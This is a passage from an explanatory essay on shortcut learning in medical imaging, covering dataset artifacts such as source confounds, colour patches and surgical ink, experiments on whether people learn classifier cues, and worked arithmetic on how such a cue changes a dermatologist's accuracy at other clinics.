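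Mount Sinai and the NIH had each supplied films with and without pneumonia, but in this dataset the source determined the label completely. In the formula above, p is 1 and q is 0, so a network could achieve a perfect AUC just by recognising the source. It could do this from any consistent difference between the sources, such as the arrows that authors add to published figures.

The networks did very well on held-out images but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the region of Valencia in Spain. DeGrave and colleagues then trained networks on the Spanish X-rays, which they had expected to be safer because the positive and negative images came from the same region. These networks also did well on held-out images and poorly on images from elsewhere. The positive and negative images still came from separate collections, which covered different periods, and the negative ones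 were from a single hospital while the positive ones were from several.

DeGrave and colleagues tested particular cues by swapping the left/right markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative film. The predicted log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 in the negative film, multiplying the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 in the positive film, dividing them by about 280. Swapping random patches of the same size rarely had as large an effect. In another negative film, they moved the shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to be in the COVID-19 images, and the predicted odds rose again. These results come from only a few images, but they show how much a marker or a patient's position can affect a prediction.

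Performance still dropped on the new Spanish films when DeGrave and colleagues counted them as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. They made this check because films that authors choose for publication probably show more obvious disease than those of patients who simply tested positive, so the Spanish films may have been harder to classify. Simpler models didn't generalise any better.

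Even the performance that survived in new hospitals may have come from shortcuts rather than signs of disease. In films from new hospitals, networks could also recognise a patient's sex and whether the X-rays had passed through the chest from the front or the back. If either property is correlated with COVID-19 in both collections, a shortcut based on it will pass an external test. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the performance came from real signs of the disease. This is plausible, but their experiments show only that such shortcuts can carry over, and don't measure how much they contributed.

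Skin images have a milder version of the same problem. For *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) retrieved 19,298 benign and 2,506 malignant images from a widely used public archive run by the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). Coloured patches, which photographers use to calibrate colours, appeared in 8,973 of the benign images and in none of the malignant ones. The images probably came from clinics with different routines. A group that photographed harmless moles may have used the patches, while the groups that contributed cancers didn't.

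By the formula, a rule that ranks images without a patch above images with one has an AUC of 0.73 in this collection, although it uses no information about the skin. Unlike ink, which makes a lesion seem malignant, a patch makes it seem harmless, so it can cause a classifier to miss a cancer. When Nauta and colleagues inserted patches into 361 images of malignant lesions, their classifier misdiagnosed significantly more of them.

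*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) describes the reverse error, in which networks that depend on the patch lose accuracy on harmless moles without one. It also notes that the photographs with patches consistently have a smaller scale than the others, which may make them easier to classify even for a network that ignores the patch. Erasing every patch from the archive would therefore leave the difference in scale as another trace of where the photographs came from.

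### Predictions that nobody can explain

Drains and patches are visible objects in the picture, but Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) showed that a network may not need anything so visible. They trained networks on knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an American research project on joint disease, to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. The AUC was 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. The beer result is about as accurate as predicting cancer from a missing patch in the ISIC collection.

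Drinking beer has no plausible visible effect on a knee, so the network must have used image properties that correlate with drinking it. Some of these properties may come from the equipment. Hill told Healthcare in Europe, a medical news site, that the algorithm could even learn to predict the year of an X-ray. If both the machines and the patients' drinking habits differ between years or clinics, an image's appearance will help predict whether the patient drinks beer.

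The rest of the predictive signal may come from the patients' bodies. *RoentMod*, a study of shortcuts in chest X-ray models, notes that networks can accurately estimate age, sex and body size from medical images. If 70% of the people who avoid beer were women, but only 45% of those who drink it, sex alone would predict beer drinking with an AUC of 0.625. This signal would not be an artifact, since the link between sex and beer drinking would also exist outside the dataset, but the network would not be detecting a sign of beer drinking in the knee.

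Several faint traces may contribute at once, which makes it hard to predict when the link will break. A new X-ray machine might break it, or it might last until someone tries the network on people with different habits. *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (Koback, Hill and colleagues, 2024) recommends preparing X-ray images carefully. That should help with markers and other known differences, but people can't deliberately remove traces they don't know about.

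The absurdity of the label revealed the problem. If the same X-rays had predicted future knee surgery with an AUC of 0.73, readers might well have concluded that the network had found an early sign of joint damage. It might have found one, but the AUC would have been the same if the network had relied on the year of the X-ray.

### Shortcuts in newer models

Most of these studies tested networks that are small by current standards, but more recent work suggests that the problem persists. *Mask of Truth* (2025) covered different parts of medical images and measured how well networks could still classify them. It found strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays, where networks could rely on parts of the image unrelated to the disease.

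The same test revealed nothing suspicious in the eye photographs the researchers used to detect glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve. They don't take this as proof that the network used the right signs. A network can rely on the correct region of an image but the wrong feature within it, and neither masking nor a heat map would necessarily expose that.

Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data, and adapt it to particular tasks. According to *SHORTKIT-ML*, a 2026 paper on detecting shortcuts in such models, this makes shortcuts more serious because a shortcut in the original model can spread to every task built on it. In older networks, an artifact in one archive usually affected one diagnosis. A foundation model that has learned to recognise hospitals could carry that ability into every diagnosis developers later train it to make.

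*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports on models that process images together with text, including some adapted for medicine. Their average results were good, but their performance collapsed on particular diagnoses. Because the NIH collection labels some images taken after treatment as positive, the researchers repeated their main experiment on a collection in which a radiologist had outlined every pneumothorax. An average hid the failure here, as it did in the study by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues. But a model can fail on a diagnosis for many reasons, and the result doesn't show that drains or any other artifact were responsible.

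Differences in how clinics take their images are also hard to audit. Auditors usually divide the test images by recorded attributes, such as the patient's sex, and compare results across groups. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that this can't detect problems caused by image properties that nobody recorded. Methods that look for unusual images tend to miss subtle differences. The reversed colours at Mount Sinai would have been easy to check for, but Zech and colleagues had to notice them first.

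For skin images, researchers have a long list of features to check. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) presents a method for searching a network for concepts that people can name. It classes ink, rulers, plasters, coloured patches, hair and dark corners as spurious in the ISIC images. It also classes reddened skin as spurious, although redness is part of the patient and not added by a clinic. That is a medical judgement, and a doctor could reasonably disagree.

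*Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, a review of research published between 2010 and 2024, concludes that most machine learning studies in medical imaging neither test for shortcuts nor report on them. (The effect is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended signals from people around it.) Anyone who extracts a concept from a published network to teach it to doctors will therefore often have to investigate the concept's origin themselves.

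## Which artifacts people can learn

A neural network can use any trace that lowers its loss, including traces too faint for a doctor to use, so some artifacts that mislead networks will never become part of a doctor's own judgement. A pen mark is easy to see and name, and a trainee could learn the ink rule from a single sentence. It is much harder to imagine anyone learning the traces that let networks predict beer drinking from knee X-rays. Most artifacts fall between these two, and experiments on how people learn from classifiers give some idea of which ones people can learn.

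### Learning a rule about the background

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested whether people could learn to predict a classifier's answers. They trained one classifier on a biased set of husky and wolf photographs, so it told the two apart by the background, such as snow or grass, rather than by the animal. The background was therefore a dataset artifact that anybody can see and name.

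They recruited 1,150 people online and analysed the answers of the 723 who passed their screening, spread over three tasks. Each task had three sessions, in which participants studied five images with the classifier's answers and then predicted its answers for seven new images. One group saw the training images without heat maps. Six other groups also saw heat maps, each made by a different method, and an eighth saw maps of eye-catching areas that had nothing to do with the classifier. Nobody saw a map during the test, but participants could look back at the training images.

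The classifier was wrong about half of the husky and wolf pictures that participants saw, so someone who recognised every animal and ignored the background would agree with it only 50% of the time. Without heat maps, participants agreed with it on 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9% of the test images in the three sessions. With Grad-CAM heat maps, they agreed on 77.6%, 85.7% and 84.1%. With the irrelevant maps, they agreed on 53.3%, 61.0% and 61.4%, so the improvement didn't come just from having something extra to look at.

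The participants without maps could see the snow as clearly as everyone else, but they had made little progress after 15 pictures. Participants needed something to draw their attention to the background if they were to learn it that quickly.

Participants were scored against the classifier's output, so someone with a perfect score would have named the right animal in only half of the pictures. They also knew that their task was to predict the classifier, so the scores don't show whether they would have used snow to identify a wolf themselves.

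Highlighting can also help people learn the categories themselves rather than how a model behaves. *Teaching categories to human learners with visual explanations* (2018) describes a teaching program that highlights the parts of an image responsible for its label. On difficult categories, people taught this way scored higher on average than people taught by existing methods. The same technique would presumably teach an artifact just as well if the highlighted part were a ruler or a patch of ink.

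### Knowing where to look and what to look for

The other two tasks were harder. In one, the classifier told apart leaves from two plant families. Colin and colleagues chose these families because overall shape doesn't separate them, so participants had to notice subtler features, such as the veins or edges. In the other, the classifier sorted two kinds of fox, and again half of its answers were wrong.

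To compare the heat maps, Colin and colleagues calculated a score they call utility:

Utility-K = P(ψ⁽ᴷ⁾(x) = f(x)) / P(ψ⁽⁰⁾(x) = f(x))

Here f(x) is the classifier's answer for a new image x, ψ⁽ᴷ⁾(x) is the prediction of a person who has studied K training images with heat maps, and ψ⁽⁰⁾(x) is the prediction of a person who has studied the same images without them. The zero refers to the missing heat maps, not to the number of training images. In the first husky session, Grad-CAM's utility was 77.6 / 55.7, or 1.39. Over all three sessions it was 1.34, so people with the maps matched the classifier's answer about a third more often than people without them.

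The first and last rows of this table follow from the published percentages, and the rest are the utilities over three sessions:

| | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average agreement without a map | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Irrelevant map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
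| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Highest possible utility | 1.62 | 1.33 | 1.67 |

The background in the husky task was easier to learn than the leaf classifier's strategy, but by less than it appears from the best utility scores, 1.34 for huskies and 1.13 for leaves, because the tasks had different baselines. People without maps already agreed with the leaf classifier 75% of the time, so even perfect agreement would have given a utility of only about 1.33. Grad-CAM closed 54% of the gap between the baseline and perfect agreement on huskies, and the best maps closed about 40% of it on leaves.

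The leaf result is relevant to the hope of teaching machine concepts to doctors because novices got better at predicting a strategy that they didn't know beforehand and that had no obvious name. But the effect was small, and only three of the six kinds of map were significantly better than no map.

None of the maps helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suspect that this is because a heat map shows where to look but not what to look for. It can show that the classifier uses the ears, for example, but not whether pointed or rounded ears count as evidence for one kind of fox. Using software that approximates human judgements of similarity, they found that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions looked alike in both categories, and the fox regions were very similar. The explanation is reasonable, but it rests on three tasks that also differed in other ways. Alternatively, the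 fox classifier's mistakes may not have followed any rule simple enough for a person to learn from 15 images.

*CRAFT* (2022) tested the idea by giving people both kinds of information. Its method breaks down a network's activations into concepts and illustrates each with small crops from images where the concept is strong. A heat map shows where the concept appears in a particular picture. On the husky task, participants taught this way agreed with the classifier on 90.6%, 97.3% and 95.5% of the images, for a utility of 1.53. The crops alone gave 1.38, slightly more than Grad-CAM. The full method reached 1.15 on leaves but only 0.87 on foxes, where it again failed to help.

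Crops can show people what examples of a concept have in common, even if the concept has no name. In a separate experiment, people saw five crops from the same category of image, four illustrating one concept and one illustrating another. Guessing would find the odd one out 20% of the time, but people without a background in computer vision found it 61% of the time and machine learning experts 70%. Crops are therefore a promising way to teach unfamiliar signs of disease and unfamiliar artifacts.

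### How many examples a cue needs

Five pictures were enough for most people to learn the background rule from *CRAFT*'s explanations. Without an explanation, the number of examples a learner needs depends on how strongly the cue predicts the answer.

Consider a learner who already knows which cue to watch and keeps a perfect count. As before, p and q are the shares of diseased and healthy cases that have the cue. After n cases of each kind, the difference that the learner has observed between the two shares has a standard error of √([p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / n). The expected difference, p − q, is twice this standard error when

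n = 4[p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

In the invented collection from the background section, ink appears on 40% of melanomas and 5% of harmless moles. The formula gives an n of about 10, so a careful trainee could begin to suspect a connection after 20 photographs. If a weaker cue appeared in 55% of one group and 45% of the other, n would be about 200, and the trainee would need 400 photographs. In practice people would need more, because they don't know in advance which cue matters, and in a small sample some irrelevant cues will correlate with the diagnosis by chance.

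The knee X-rays may be an extreme version of the second case. Suppose that a picture contains 20 independent traces, each present in 55% of the X-rays of people who drink beer and 45% of the X-rays of people who don't. A program that counted the traces would reach an AUC of about 0.74, close to the 0.73 of the network that predicted beer drinking. The number 20 is invented, but the example shows that traces that are nearly useless individually can together give a fairly accurate prediction. A network can adjust its response to all of them at once, while a person would have to notice 20 tiny differences, keep track of each over hundreds of images and add them up.

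A trace that covers the whole picture isn't necessarily hard to learn. If one clinic's camera gave every photograph a strong yellow tint, the tint would be as easy to learn as ink.

### Cues that people overlook

In *Feature blindness* (Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers, 2022), people failed to learn some cues that predicted the answer perfectly. The images were made of small coloured patches arranged into five bars, or segments. Participants sorted the images into five categories, so guessing would be right 20% of the time, and they were told the correct answer after every training image.

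In one experiment, the arrangement of the segments was random and each group of ten people had one useful cue. When the colour of the whole figure indicated the category, people reached 94.4% after 100 training images and 98.7% in the final test. When the cue was the average size of the patches, they scored 52.4%. They did no better than guessing when the cue was the colour of one segment (21.5%) or a coloured patch in a particular place (17.5%), even after 500 training images. Neural networks learned all four cues.

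People didn't fail because of poor eyesight. In a pilot study, they could remember the position of a single patch and point to it in another image with an error of about a quarter of the patch's width. Revealing the cue didn't help much either. Malhotra and colleagues repeated the experiment with new participants, described the cue to them, highlighted it in two examples, showed each image for three seconds instead of one, and offered a larger bonus. The new participants still performed at chance when the cue was the segment or the patch.

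Malhotra and colleagues think the demands on memory were too great. To learn the segment rule, someone might have to remember five colours from each image and compare them with the colours in earlier images of the same category. The difficulty of learning the rule also limits what the result implies for medicine. Participants knew what kind of cue to look for, but they still had to work out which colour or position belonged to which of the five categories, whereas a trainee who is told that violet ink suggests melanoma already knows the rule. Radiologists can also look at a film for longer than three seconds.

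In other experiments in the series, people could use the shape of the figure, one other property, or both. When the other property was the colour of a segment, the position of a patch or the average patch size, people learned the shape and ignored the other property, even when a useful shape was present in only 80% of the training images and the other cue was present in all of them. Overall colour was the exception, with 13 of 25 people relying on it and 12 on shape when the two were equally reliable. When colour was more reliable, 18 relied on it. Few people used both cues, and nobody switched from one to the other during training.

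If doctors learn in a similar way, their habits may partly protect them from artifacts. A dermatologist who gets good results by judging a mole's shape and colour has little reason to start looking at the skin around it. The dermatologist would be more likely to learn an artifact that changed something they already judge, such as the colour of the whole picture. Teaching a machine concept can remove this protection, because its purpose is to make experts attend to something they have been ignoring.

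### Using a rule without being able to describe it

People who learn a cue may not know what they have learned. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would classify line graphs. The graphs were artificial, so participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. A highlighted region was meant to show which part of each graph had determined the AI's answer, and its accuracy varied between groups. Participants practised on 20 graphs with feedback and then predicted the AI's answers for 20 more, with the highlighting still visible.

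Even when the highlighting was entirely accurate, only some participants did much better than chance. Less accurate highlighting mainly reduced the number of people who found the rule, rather than lowering everyone's score by a similar amount. An average gain can therefore come from some people learning a concept while others learn nothing. In a teachability test with four experts, this difference between people could by itself decide the result.

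Some participants predicted the AI's answers well but described the wrong pattern when Baer and colleagues asked what the AI had used. They may have noticed another pattern that usually led to the same answer, or responded to the right one without being able to describe it. In a clinic, a trainee could similarly describe a sensible feature to a supervisor while relying on an artifact.

### Picking up errors without being taught

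Nobody in these experiments had to be misled about the task, because they were openly trying to predict a machine or learn an arbitrary category. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, studied people who already knew the right rule and were trying to apply it. Participants decided whether images of tissue showed a fictitious disease. Each image contained dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended on which colour was in the majority. (The colour that indicated disease varied between participants.)

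Some participants saw recommendations from a supposed AI system, which was right about 50 of 60 images and wrong about all 10 images with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. In the first experiment, with 169 psychology students, participants who saw the recommendations misclassified an average of 2.21 of these 10 images, compared with 0.69 for those who worked alone.

The second experiment, with 199 people recruited online, added a phase without recommendations. The assisted group got 35% of the critical images wrong while the system was on and 18% wrong after it was switched off. The unassisted group got 6% and 5% wrong in the same two phases. In the second phase, Vicente and Matute included five images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which have no correct answer. People who had used the system classified an average of 2.91 of the five in the direction of its earlier errors, compared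 with 2.15 in the unassisted group.

In the third experiment, 197 people did the task both with and without the system. Those who began with it made errors on 37% of the critical images, and on 33% when they later worked without it. Those who began alone made errors on only 7%, but this rose to 37% once they saw the recommendations. Practicing with the correct rule first did not visibly reduce their errors with the system. About 81% of all participants said they had noticed mistakes in the recommendations.

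Vicente and Matute offer two explanations for the errors that remained. People may have needed time to start examining the images carefully again, or they may have learned a new standard from the system. The second explanation better fits the results for images with equal numbers of cells and for the third experiment, where the error rate hardly fell. The rate halved in the second experiment, so slow readjustment may have contributed there.

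These participants learned a machine's mistaken answers for one kind of image, not an artifact such as a pen mark or a scanner label. Still, the experiments show that people can keep making a machine's errors after they stop using it, even when they know a simple rule that would prevent them. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports a similar pattern across a range of tasks and algorithms, in which people who repeatedly interacted with biased AI systems became more biased themselves.

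### Whether warnings help

The obvious precaution is to tell people that the machine makes mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested this with the same task in three experiments, with 175, 198 and 243 participants. Everyone classified 60 images in the first phase and 25 in the second, when no group had recommendations. The table gives the error rates on the kind of image that the system always got wrong:

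| Experiment | Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Told that 20% of recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | Told that 80% of recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | Told nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning about errors and bias | about 17% | about 14% |
| 2 | No warning | about 30% | about 28% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
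| 3 | General warning, no recommendations | 4% | 6% |

The figures for the second experiment are averages across two subgroups, one whose system raised false alarms and one whose system missed disease. The type of error had no significant effect on how often people copied the errors.

Warned participants made fewer errors in every comparison, but the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. In the first experiment, the only significant difference was between people told that 20% of the recommendations were wrong and people told nothing, and only in the second half of the assisted phase. After the system was switched off, the groups no longer differed significantly. The second experiment gives the best support for warnings, because its groups differed significantly over the whole task.

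In the third experiment, the two groups that used the system didn't differ significantly from each other in either phase. Vicente and Matute still conclude that the warning reduced the lasting effect, because in the second phase only the unwarned group made significantly more errors than people who had never had recommendations. This compares the two groups only indirectly, and the direct difference between them, 15% against 24%, could be due to chance.

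The warnings also didn't measurably change how people classified the ambiguous images in the first two experiments, perhaps because the messages didn't identify the images on which the system failed. A trainee who is told "This system can be biased" has no reason to distrust ink in particular. A warning that named the ink might work much better, but someone would have to find the artifact first.

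### Evidence from clinicians

Almost all of these participants were students or people recruited online. Doctors might be better at resisting a bad cue, but they might also be better at learning one, since they have years of practice picking up subtle patterns.

A case at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto suggests that a clinician can learn from a model just by watching it. According to the hospital's *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care*, the nurse practitioner Mandy Rickard oversaw a model that judged the severity of a kidney condition from ultrasound images. The hospital was still testing the model and did not use its answers to guide treatment. Rickard eventually found that she could anticipate the model's answers. Over three years, the share of children with the condition she sent for an invasive scan fell from 80% to 58%.

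The hospital attributes her improved reading of the images to the model, but she is only one person, there was no comparison group, and three more years of experience could also have changed her decisions. It is also unclear which cues she learned. Some could be artifacts of how the hospital collected its ultrasounds, and a fall in the number of scans wouldn't reveal that. To find out, one would need to know whether the children who avoided a scan turned out not to need it.

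*Doctors vs. Algorithms* examines how doctors respond when a machine's classification is wrong. An AI system sorted patients by their supposed sensitivity to a treatment that actually worked equally well for all of them. The physicians gave the treatment more often to patients classified as highly sensitive and judged it more effective for them. Most did not correct this belief when they saw how the patients recovered. A second experiment, in which the treatment worked for nobody, had the same results.

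Those physicians were relying on a label the system supplied, so the experiments don't show that they learned to recognise a cue in an image. None of the studies described here deliberately taught clinicians a known artifact. The most direct evidence that people can learn one comes from the husky task, whose participants had no medical training and knew they were predicting a machine's output. Clinicians in a teachability test would have more expertise, but they would also have been told that the concept might help them recognise a disease.

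## How an artifact raises an expert's accuracy, and when the gain reverses

An artifact can raise even a skilled expert's score, because it carries information that the expert's own judgement lacks, but the gain can become a loss on other data. In an invented example, a collection contains photographs of 500 melanomas and 500 harmless moles (naevi). A dermatologist who looks only at the lesion has a sensitivity and a specificity of 80%, so she is right about 400 of the melanomas and 400 of the moles, or 800 of the 1,000 cases.

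Real dermatologists do slightly better. *Molecular Biomarkers for Melanoma Screening, Diagnosis and Prognosis* (Deacon, Smith and Judson-Torres, 2021) cites a meta-analysis of 351 studies in which dermatologists had a sensitivity of 87.5% and a specificity of 81.4%, compared with 79.9% and 70.9% for primary care physicians. The even split between melanomas and moles is less realistic, since doctors biopsy roughly 2 to 30 lesions for every melanoma they find, but it simplifies the arithmetic.

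### Combining an opinion with a cue

The odds of melanoma are the probability that a lesion is a melanoma divided by the probability that it isn't. Before anyone looks at a photograph from this collection, the odds are 500 to 500, or 1. Each observation then multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is for a melanoma than for a harmless mole. With two observations, the rule is

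posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of the opinion × likelihood ratio of the cue

The dermatologist says "melanoma" for 80% of the melanomas and 20% of the moles, so that opinion has a likelihood ratio of 4. When she says "harmless", the ratio is 20/80, or 0.25.

The rule assumes that the opinion and the cue are independent given the diagnosis. Ink must be as common on the melanomas she recognises as on those she misses, and as common on the moles she clears as on those she wrongly suspects. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023), a machine learning paper about cues whose link to the label varies from place to place, derives an equivalent rule under the same assumption. Its version multiplies the odds given the opinion alone by the odds given the cue alone, then divides by the prior odds. Both of the multiplied odds already reflect how common melanoma is, so the division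 keeps that from being counted twice.

In case A, ink appears on 70% of the melanomas and 5% of the moles. Its presence has a likelihood ratio of 14 and its absence a ratio of about 0.32. In case B, ink appears on 80% of the melanomas and 5% of the moles, which gives ratios of 16 and 0.21. These are the resulting odds of melanoma:

| Her opinion of the lesion | Ink | Odds in case A | Odds in case B |
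|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | Yes | 56 | 64 |
| Melanoma | No | 1.26 | 0.84 |
| Harmless | Yes | 3.5 | 4 |
| Harmless | No | 0.08 | 0.05 |

To get as many cases right as possible, she should answer "melanoma" whenever the odds exceed 1. In case A, that means answering "melanoma" if she thinks it is one or if there is ink. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, call this the OR rule, or "believe the positive". She now misses a melanoma only if she fails to recognise it and it has no ink. This happens for 20% of 30%, or 6%, of melanomas, so she gets 470 right. She clears a mole only if it looks harmless to her and has no ink. This happens for 80% of 95%, or 76%, of moles, so she gets 380 right, which brings her total to 850, a gain of 50.

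In case B, a lesion that looks like melanoma but has no ink is slightly more likely to be harmless than to be melanoma. The best rule therefore uses only the ink, and someone who had never seen a melanoma could apply it just as well as the expert. It gets 400 melanomas and 475 moles right, a total of 875, compared with 860 for the OR rule. The ink-only rule becomes better than the OR rule once ink appears on more than 76.25% of the melanomas, because the absence of ink then outweighs the expert's opinion.

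Less skilled readers reach this point sooner and gain more. In case A, primary care physicians with the average accuracy above would already do best by using ink alone, which would raise their accuracy from 75.4% to 82.5%. Average dermatologists would do best with the OR rule, which would raise their accuracy from about 84.5% to 86.8%.

### What happens at other clinics

Suppose the dermatologist takes each rule, unchanged, to clinics that also have 500 melanomas and 500 moles but mark them differently:

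| Clinic | Lesion only | Case A rule (either) | Case B rule (ink only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original collection | 800 | 850 | 875 |
| Inks every lesion | 800 | 500 | 500 |
| Inks half of each kind | 800 | 650 | 500 |
| Inks no lesion | 800 | 800 | 500 |

If every lesion has ink, both rules classify every lesion as melanoma. The network in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* made a milder version of this error, and its specificity fell by almost half. If no lesion has ink, the dermatologist using the case A rule relies on her own judgment, so she loses only the accuracy the rule had added. The case B rule classifies every lesion as harmless and misses all 500 melanomas.

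A short formula covers every other marking habit. If a clinic inks a share p of its melanomas and a share q of its moles, the number of correct answers out of 1,000 is

Case A rule: 800 + 100p − 400q

Case B rule: 500 + 500(p − q)

The case A rule can correct her answer only on the 100 melanomas she would miss, but it can make her wrong on the 400 moles she would clear. So it is more accurate than her own judgement only if ink is more than four times as common on melanomas as on moles. The case B rule is more accurate than her judgement only if the shares of melanomas and moles with ink differ by more than 60 percentage points.

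Ink can therefore lower her score even where it is still a sign of melanoma. At a clinic that inks 50% of melanomas and 15% of moles, an inked lesion is more than three times as likely to be a melanoma as a mole. But she would get only 790 lesions right there with the case A rule and 675 with the case B rule, compared with 800 if she ignored the ink.

The rules' accuracy also depends on the proportion of melanomas. If a clinic inks every lesion and only 10% are melanomas, both rules have an accuracy of 10%, while the dermatologist's own judgement would still be right 80% of the time. *Implementation of Total Body Photography for Skin Cancer Early Detection*, a review, lists a British nurse-led service with a similar proportion, where 41 of the 345 lesions removed (12%) were melanomas. If the staff had inked every lesion before removing it, either rule would have been right about only those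 41. Conversely, at a clinic that uses no ink and has 10% melanomas, the case B rule would have an accuracy of 90% while detecting no melanomas.

Real collections differ widely in how much ink they contain. *Global Saliency* (Pfau, Young and colleagues, 2019) studied 12,563 clinical photographs, about two thirds of which had ink marking the site of a biopsy. The ink appeared on 58% of the melanomas and 48% of the naevi, a much weaker link than in the invented example. At those rates, the case A rule would get 666 of 1,000 evenly split cases right and the case B rule 550. *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* (Wegley, Hoog and colleagues, 2026) found ink in only 621 of the 25,331 images in ISIC 2019, a dataset from the ISIC archive. A reader who followed the ink alone would call more than 97% of those lesions harmless.

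### Why held-out cases give no warning

Held-out cases have the same link between ink and melanoma as the teaching cases, so the dermatologist can expect to score about 85% on them in case A and 87.5% in case B. Adding more held-out cases only gives a more precise measure of her accuracy under that link. In case A, where ink appears on 70% of melanomas and 5% of moles, the standard error of her score falls from about 1.1 percentage points with 1,000 cases to 0.1 with 100,000.

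Someone who suspected the ink could split the held-out cases into those with ink and those without. In case A, they would find that the expert was right about 80% of the clean lesions, the same as before the lesson, and wrong about every inked mole. But when a machine concept has no name, people may not know which property to split the cases by.

### When the ink records another doctor's suspicion

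A doctor who inks a suspicious mole has probably noticed some of the same irregular borders and colours the dermatologist looks for, so most inked melanomas will be ones the dermatologist would have recognised anyway. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes the general effect, which is that when two tests tend to agree, the second is less sensitive among cases the first missed.

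Suppose that ink still appears on 70% of the melanomas, but on 75% of those she recognises and only 50% of those she misses. It still appears on 5% of the moles, but on 13% of those she wrongly suspects and 3% of the rest. The OR rule now gets 838 cases right instead of 850. The effect on her confidence is larger. If she suspects a lesion and it has ink, multiplying the likelihood ratios counts some of the same evidence twice and gives odds of 56 to 1, when the true odds are 300 to 13, or about 23 to 1.

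If the overlap were complete, she would already suspect every inked lesion, so the OR rule would change none of her answers and her score would stay at 800. She could still reach 825 by replacing her judgement with the other doctor's and following the ink alone, because that doctor inked only 25 harmless moles while she suspects 100.

Dependence can also work in her favour. As Fanshawe and colleagues explain, the OR rule is more sensitive when the two tests tend to miss different cases. If the other doctor inked moles because patients said they were growing, which a single photograph can't show, the ink might identify many melanomas she would miss. *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* treats a check for independence as necessary before relying on the simple calculation. A clinic with biopsy results could check this by comparing how often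 ink appears on the melanomas she recognised and on those she missed.

### When it is rational to use the cue

Using the ink makes sense if the dermatologist stays at one site, knows how strongly ink and diagnosis are linked there, has someone checking that the link still holds, and wants only to predict diagnoses at that site. For example, the clinic might use the ink to decide which waiting photographs a specialist should examine first.

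The clinic needs confirmed diagnoses to check the link between ink and melanoma, because a count of inked lesions can't show whether the link has changed. In case A, 37.5% of all lesions have ink. If the clinic began to ink 37.5% of the melanomas and 37.5% of the moles, the overall percentage would stay the same, but the OR rule would get only about 688 cases right. Some of the diagnoses must be for lesions that the rule calls harmless, or the clinic won't learn about the melanomas that the rule misses.

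If the dermatologist moves, she has to estimate the link again. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* shows how much this can matter, using a simulation with two cues. The first cue was right 75% of the time in every dataset. The second was right 95% and 70% of the time in two training sets, but only 10% of the time in the test set. A model trained for accuracy relied on the second cue and scored 9.9% on the test set, while a model that used only the first scored 74.9%. A third model re-estimated how the second cue related to the label in the test set and scored 89.2%, because a cue that is wrong 90% of the time is right 90% of the time when reversed.

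The third model did this without any correct answers from the test set. It used the first cue's predictions as provisional labels and corrected for their errors. The dermatologist could do something similar at a new clinic by judging the inked lesions without regard to the ink. If she calls a share m of them melanoma, her estimate of the true share is

(m + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

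At a clinic like the one in case A, she would call 285 of the 375 inked lesions melanoma, or 76%. The formula converts this to 93%, which is correct because 350 of the inked lesions are melanomas. At a clinic that inks half of its melanomas and half of its other lesions, she would call 50% of the inked lesions melanoma and the formula would also give 50%, so she would know to ignore the ink.

This works only if her sensitivity and specificity are the same at the new clinic and she can keep the ink from influencing her opinion. A dermatologist who learned the cue from examples, and can't say what she is responding to, cannot deliberately ignore it. The simulation may also overstate how well the method works. On Camelyon17, a set of medical images, all the methods performed about equally well once the researchers had tuned them properly.

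### When the reader is supposed to check the first doctor

Even at a single site with a well-monitored link, using the ink defeats the purpose if the dermatologist's job is to check the judgement it records. In case B, suppose the ink marks the lesions that a first doctor found suspicious, and that this doctor left 100 melanomas unmarked and marked 25 harmless moles. A dermatologist working independently would suspect 80 of the unmarked melanomas and 95 unmarked moles. Almost half of those 175 lesions are melanomas, and figures from Deacon and colleagues show that doctors often biopsy lesions with a far lower risk. She would also clear 20 of the 25 marked moles. If she follows the ink instead, her score rises from 800 to 875, but she corrects none of the first doctor's mistakes.

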